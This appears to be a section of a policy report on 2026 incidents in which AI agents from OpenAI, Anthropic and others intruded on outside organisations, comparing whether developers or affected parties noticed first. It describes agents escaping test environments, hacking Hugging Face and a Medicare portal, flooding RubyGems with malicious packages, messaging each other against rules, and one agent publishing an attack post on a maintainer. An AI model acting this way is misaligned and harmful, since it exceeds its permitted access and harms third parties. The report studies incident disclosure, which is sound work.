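Even with all this evidence, Hugging Face did not know whom to tell. It informed law enforcement and published what it had found. The link to OpenAI emerged when OpenAI's staff made a routine request for Hugging Face to replace credentials that OpenAI had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the hostname of an OpenAI server and an account on another service where the agents kept files. The programmer Willison (2026) gives the same account in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference.

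OpenAI's first public statement, on 21 July, credited its security team with discovering the anomalous activity (OpenAI, 2026). The team had found the activity in OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI connected it to the break-in only after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion and compared evidence. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI had heard about it.

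OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to the same hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, told the server software's maker about the security flaw the next day, and resumed the tests the day after that. The prompt notice suggests that OpenAI could contact an outside company quickly once it knew it had something to report.

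Web Bot Auth would not have helped Hugging Face identify the agents, because nobody at OpenAI intended them to visit Hugging Face. The agents used other people's credentials and sent some of their traffic through other companies' services, and the hostname identified OpenAI only by accident.

With a known contact at OpenAI, Hugging Face might have sent its message several days earlier, depending on when it found the hostname. An earlier message could not have prevented the break-in, which was over by 13 July, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before 19 July, when the agents were still breaking into more of OpenAI's own systems.

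The incident also affected people who had no contact with either company's investigators. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company, had left an application open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the attack. Modal's own platform was unharmed. By 28 July, OpenAI had found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would notify the services' owners, so the account holders would depend on those services to tell them.

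### Outsiders who traced agents to OpenAI

On 11 May, agents started flooding RubyGems with malicious packages. The next day, Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team announced the attack on social media and said that RubyGems had paused new sign-ups. The pause lasted several days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. On 11 September, the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit AI safety group, published a report that attributed the attack to OpenAI's agents. The group understood from conversations with people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them.

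The group worked from public traces. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and an AI appeared to have written the code. OpenAI had already acknowledged that the agents on the German wiki were its own, and the RubyGems agents had looked for the same kind of files and retrieved them in the same way. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. The "oai" label is weaker evidence because anyone could have entered it.

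OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems. Willison saw two possible explanations for its earlier silence, either that it could not find the attack in its own logs or that it had found the attack and decided not to tell RubyGems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* supports the first explanation. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the attack.

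A known contact might have made the most difference in the RubyGems case. If Mensfeld's team had sent OpenAI the package names on 12 May, OpenAI could have searched its training records for them and might have learned, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, that its agents were disrupting other organisations. But the staff who investigated the June alert let the test continue even though they knew the test was OpenAI's own, so a stranger's email in May might have had no more effect.

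In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that agents had also probed Hugging Face as early as 13 May, taking over two users' accounts and sending strangely formatted files to the company's servers. Two outside experts told Reuters that the activity fitted what was known about OpenAI's agents. None of the researchers found evidence that the agents had broken in.

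OpenAI and the researchers disagree about how much of this was new. The company's August report says an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May to look for a file. The researchers said the probing went further. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May event and privately notified Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller flagged. He argues that catching the agents in May could have prevented the July break-in. OpenAI acknowledges more generally that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

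Other outsiders found much milder misconduct. The Nightingale Collective reported on the German wiki in early September. Six independent investigators then identified ten more websites where the agents had left messages, according to ITPro, citing Reuters. They included a high-school teacher's chemistry site, the personal sites of Polish technology workers and a university's link shortener. The agents did not hack these sites, and their messages resembled spam. An owner who saw one could easily have deleted it without wondering who sent it.

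Signatures could have helped these small sites more than they could have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI's research systems can route agents' web traffic through a gateway the company controls. If the agents reached the wikis that way, the gateway could have signed every request, whatever the agents were trying to do. The teacher could then have found OpenAI's address in the site's log. But this would have worked only for traffic that went through the gateway, and the teacher would still have needed a reason to look at the log.

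### Intrusions that developers found first

Some organisations learned about an intrusion only because a developer told them. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) describes an agent that got past the controls on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There was no sign that it had reached patient records. Apparently, the agent entered the portal in June, and OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government in September. These dates are less well documented than those for Hugging Face.

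If they are right, about a month passed between OpenAI's discovery and its notice to the government. A signature or a better list of contacts would not have shortened that month, since OpenAI already knew whose portal it was and a national government is easy to find. Some delay is reasonable while a company checks what its agent took. But the portal's staff could have started their own checks sooner if OpenAI had sent a short first notice and followed it with the details.

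Anthropic also found its incidents itself, by scanning 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) says that Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations during security tests because a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency dates the disclosure to 30 July and the earliest faulty tests to April.

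Anthropic used an AI agent to search the transcripts, and it missed a fourth intrusion because it overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. In January, Claude Opus 4.6 was taking one of these tests, which required it to break into a practice machine, and it accidentally made that machine unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but another configuration mistake prevented this. The model then left the test environment, gained administrator access to a third party's machine and continued until it reached its token limit. Staff found the overlooked tests in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic says it has notified those affected.

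A developer can therefore miss an intrusion even when it has a complete record and is looking for intrusions. METR's request helped because it made Anthropic go through its files again, although METR had not reported any misconduct. A complaint from the machine's owner would have been more direct, but the owner would first have had to notice the intrusion and connect it to Anthropic.

In India, none of the affected organisations noticed anything. The country's computer emergency team, CERT-In, announced on 15 October that AI companies had told it about agents that reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. Aryan reports in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that the agents read business records, including personal data, with credentials the organisations had left exposed. In some cases, agents found and used the same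 credential in separate operations.

An agent that logs in with a valid credential and only reads files may leave no trace except a log entry. This probably explains why developers found the quiet intrusions and outsiders found the disruptive ones. Knowing whom to contact would not have helped the Indian organisations, because they had nothing to report. Signed requests would have put a developer's address in their logs, but only if the agents' traffic had passed through a gateway that signed them.

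CERT-In's role also shows how a developer can reach many organisations by contacting only the national team, which is more likely to know whom to call at each one. However, the earlier trials of notices sent through national teams had mixed results, and Aryan does not say when the affected organisations heard.

By early October, OpenAI had told more than a hundred organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expected this to take months. An outsider's report could speed up part of such a review by giving staff a date, hostname or package name to search for.

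### Reports that may never have reached a developer

In February, an agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. His problem was different, because the agent's owner had set it up in a way that kept any one company from seeing all of its work. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes what happened after the owner contacted him anonymously.

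The owner said the agent was a social experiment to see whether an AI could contribute to scientific software. It ran on OpenClaw and switched between models from several developers. The owner supervised it little, and when it asked about other people's comments, usually told it to respond without asking. By the owner's account, nobody told it to attack the volunteer, and nobody read the post before it appeared. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the owner told it to "act more professional" and left it running. The owner came forward six days after the attack.

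This is the only one of these cases in which a customer is known to have learned of misconduct by their own agent and had to decide what to do about it. The customer had little at stake, because the agent had neither earned nor saved them money, but they still took six days to contact the person the agent had harmed. The account may not be true. The volunteer estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20 per cent chance that its owner had directed the attack and a 5 per cent chance that no agent was involved.

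A signature would have made little difference. The agent's owner was also running it, so the key would have led back to someone who wanted to remain anonymous. A contact at each AI developer might have helped more, because the developer whose model produced the post could have searched for its text and found the account behind it. In the end, the volunteer asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its account on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's code, became inactive.

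Another maintainer rejected malicious code from an agent without knowing who had sent it. The agent offered the code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The maintainer didn't need a signature to reject the code, because code review protects a project whoever wrote the code. A contact would have let the maintainer warn the institute that its test had reached a real person.

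In September, the Spanish data protection authority announced Spain's first report of a breach blamed on an AI agent. The organisation that notified the authority said the agent had logged in to its network, changed personal data and reached invoices. The authority's deputy director warned that this was the organisation's own account and needed further analysis. He added that the use of a particular model did not mean anyone had compromised the model or its provider. If a criminal directed the agent, a voluntary signature would have been useless, but a contact at the model's developer could still have helped, because the developer might have been able to suspend the criminal's account.

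### Who came first

The table sorts these cases by who first noticed that something was wrong. It counts Anthropic's first three intrusions, the Indian intrusions and the ten websites as one case each, because the incidents within each group became public together.

| First to notice | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The affected party | Hugging Face in July, RubyGems, matplotlib, the Spanish organisation | 4 |
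| Another outsider | The German wiki, the ten further websites | 2 |
| The developer | Medicare, Anthropic's first three intrusions, Anthropic's fourth, the Indian organisations | 4 |
| Disputed | Hugging Face in May | 1 |

Outsiders noticed the incident first in six cases and developers in four. The count excludes the UK test, and cases involving Meta and Google during tests by the security firm Irregular, because it is unclear who noticed those first. When an outside firm runs the tests, an affected party might have to identify one more company. OpenAI might have known about the German wiki incident before publicly confirming it.

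The result depends heavily on what counts as a case. If each website and each of Anthropic's intrusions counted separately, outsiders would have found 15 cases and developers 6. If each organisation that OpenAI notified counted as a case, developers would probably have found far more than outsiders, although some of those organisations may already have known. Each route finds cases that the other misses, but these figures are not enough to determine which finds more misconduct.

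As far as is known, the outsiders in these six cases did not rely on the developers' reporting forms. Hugging Face and Mensfeld made public announcements, the volunteer wrote on his blog, the investigators published their findings or spoke to reporters, and the Spanish organisation told its regulator. These routes worked for cases that attracted attention, but they would work poorly for the ticket site, because few people would read a blog post about nine lost discounts.

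Outsiders' reports may also have led developers to find other cases. OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident prompted its broader review of what its agents had done, and the company may have discovered the Medicare intrusion in August through that review.

### What is missing from the record

Most of these incidents happened while a developer was training or testing its own models, so no customer had asked for the work. They therefore provide little evidence about whether customers report misconduct that benefits them. They may also make reporting look easier than it would be for the ticket site, because OpenAI and Anthropic could search their own records and had no customer's privacy to protect. The company that runs a shopping assistant may have millions of private conversations and a customer who is happy with the result.

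The agents' situation was also unusual because OpenAI ran the hacking test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. Ordinary assistants may be less likely to break into anything, but they visit far more sites and have many more chances to break small rules.

Serious cases are also much more likely to become public. Hugging Face had a security team, and its disclosure was news around the world. A shop that closes ten trial accounts may keep no record that an agent opened them. Public incidents therefore can't show how often minor misconduct happens or what share of it gets reported.

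In September, OpenAI told ITPro that its review, which puts severe cases first, also covered "lower-severity abuse such as spam-like activity". The company said it had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in.

A developer and an affected party may disagree about whether an incident is minor. When OpenAI confirmed the RubyGems incident, it said its agents had used the platform for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. RubyGems had spent hours fighting what it called a major attack, and had turned away new users for days. The agents' records may show what they were trying to do and which files they fetched, but not how many people had to work through the night. A developer that ranks cases by severity needs the affected party's account, which it may not have when it decides what to review first.

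### How long each party waited

The table gives the delay from the start of the misconduct for each case with at least a rough date. Several of these delays are upper limits, because a company may have known something before it said so in public.

| Case | Start | Affected party knew something was wrong | Developer knew its agent was responsible | Affected party knew whose agent it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
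| Hugging Face, July | 11 July | At most 5 days | 9 days | 9 days |
| RubyGems | 11 May | 1 day | About 4 months | About 4 months |
| Hugging Face, May | 13 May | Unclear | At most 15 weeks for the exposed credential, about 4 months for the probing | About 4 months for the probing |
| Medicare portal | June | About 3 months | About 2 months | About 3 months |
| Anthropic, first three | April or later | Unclear | Up to 4 months | Unclear |
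| Anthropic, fourth | January | Unclear | About 7 months | Up to 8 months |
| matplotlib | February | Probably at once | No sign that any developer knew | Owner came forward after 6 days, without a name |
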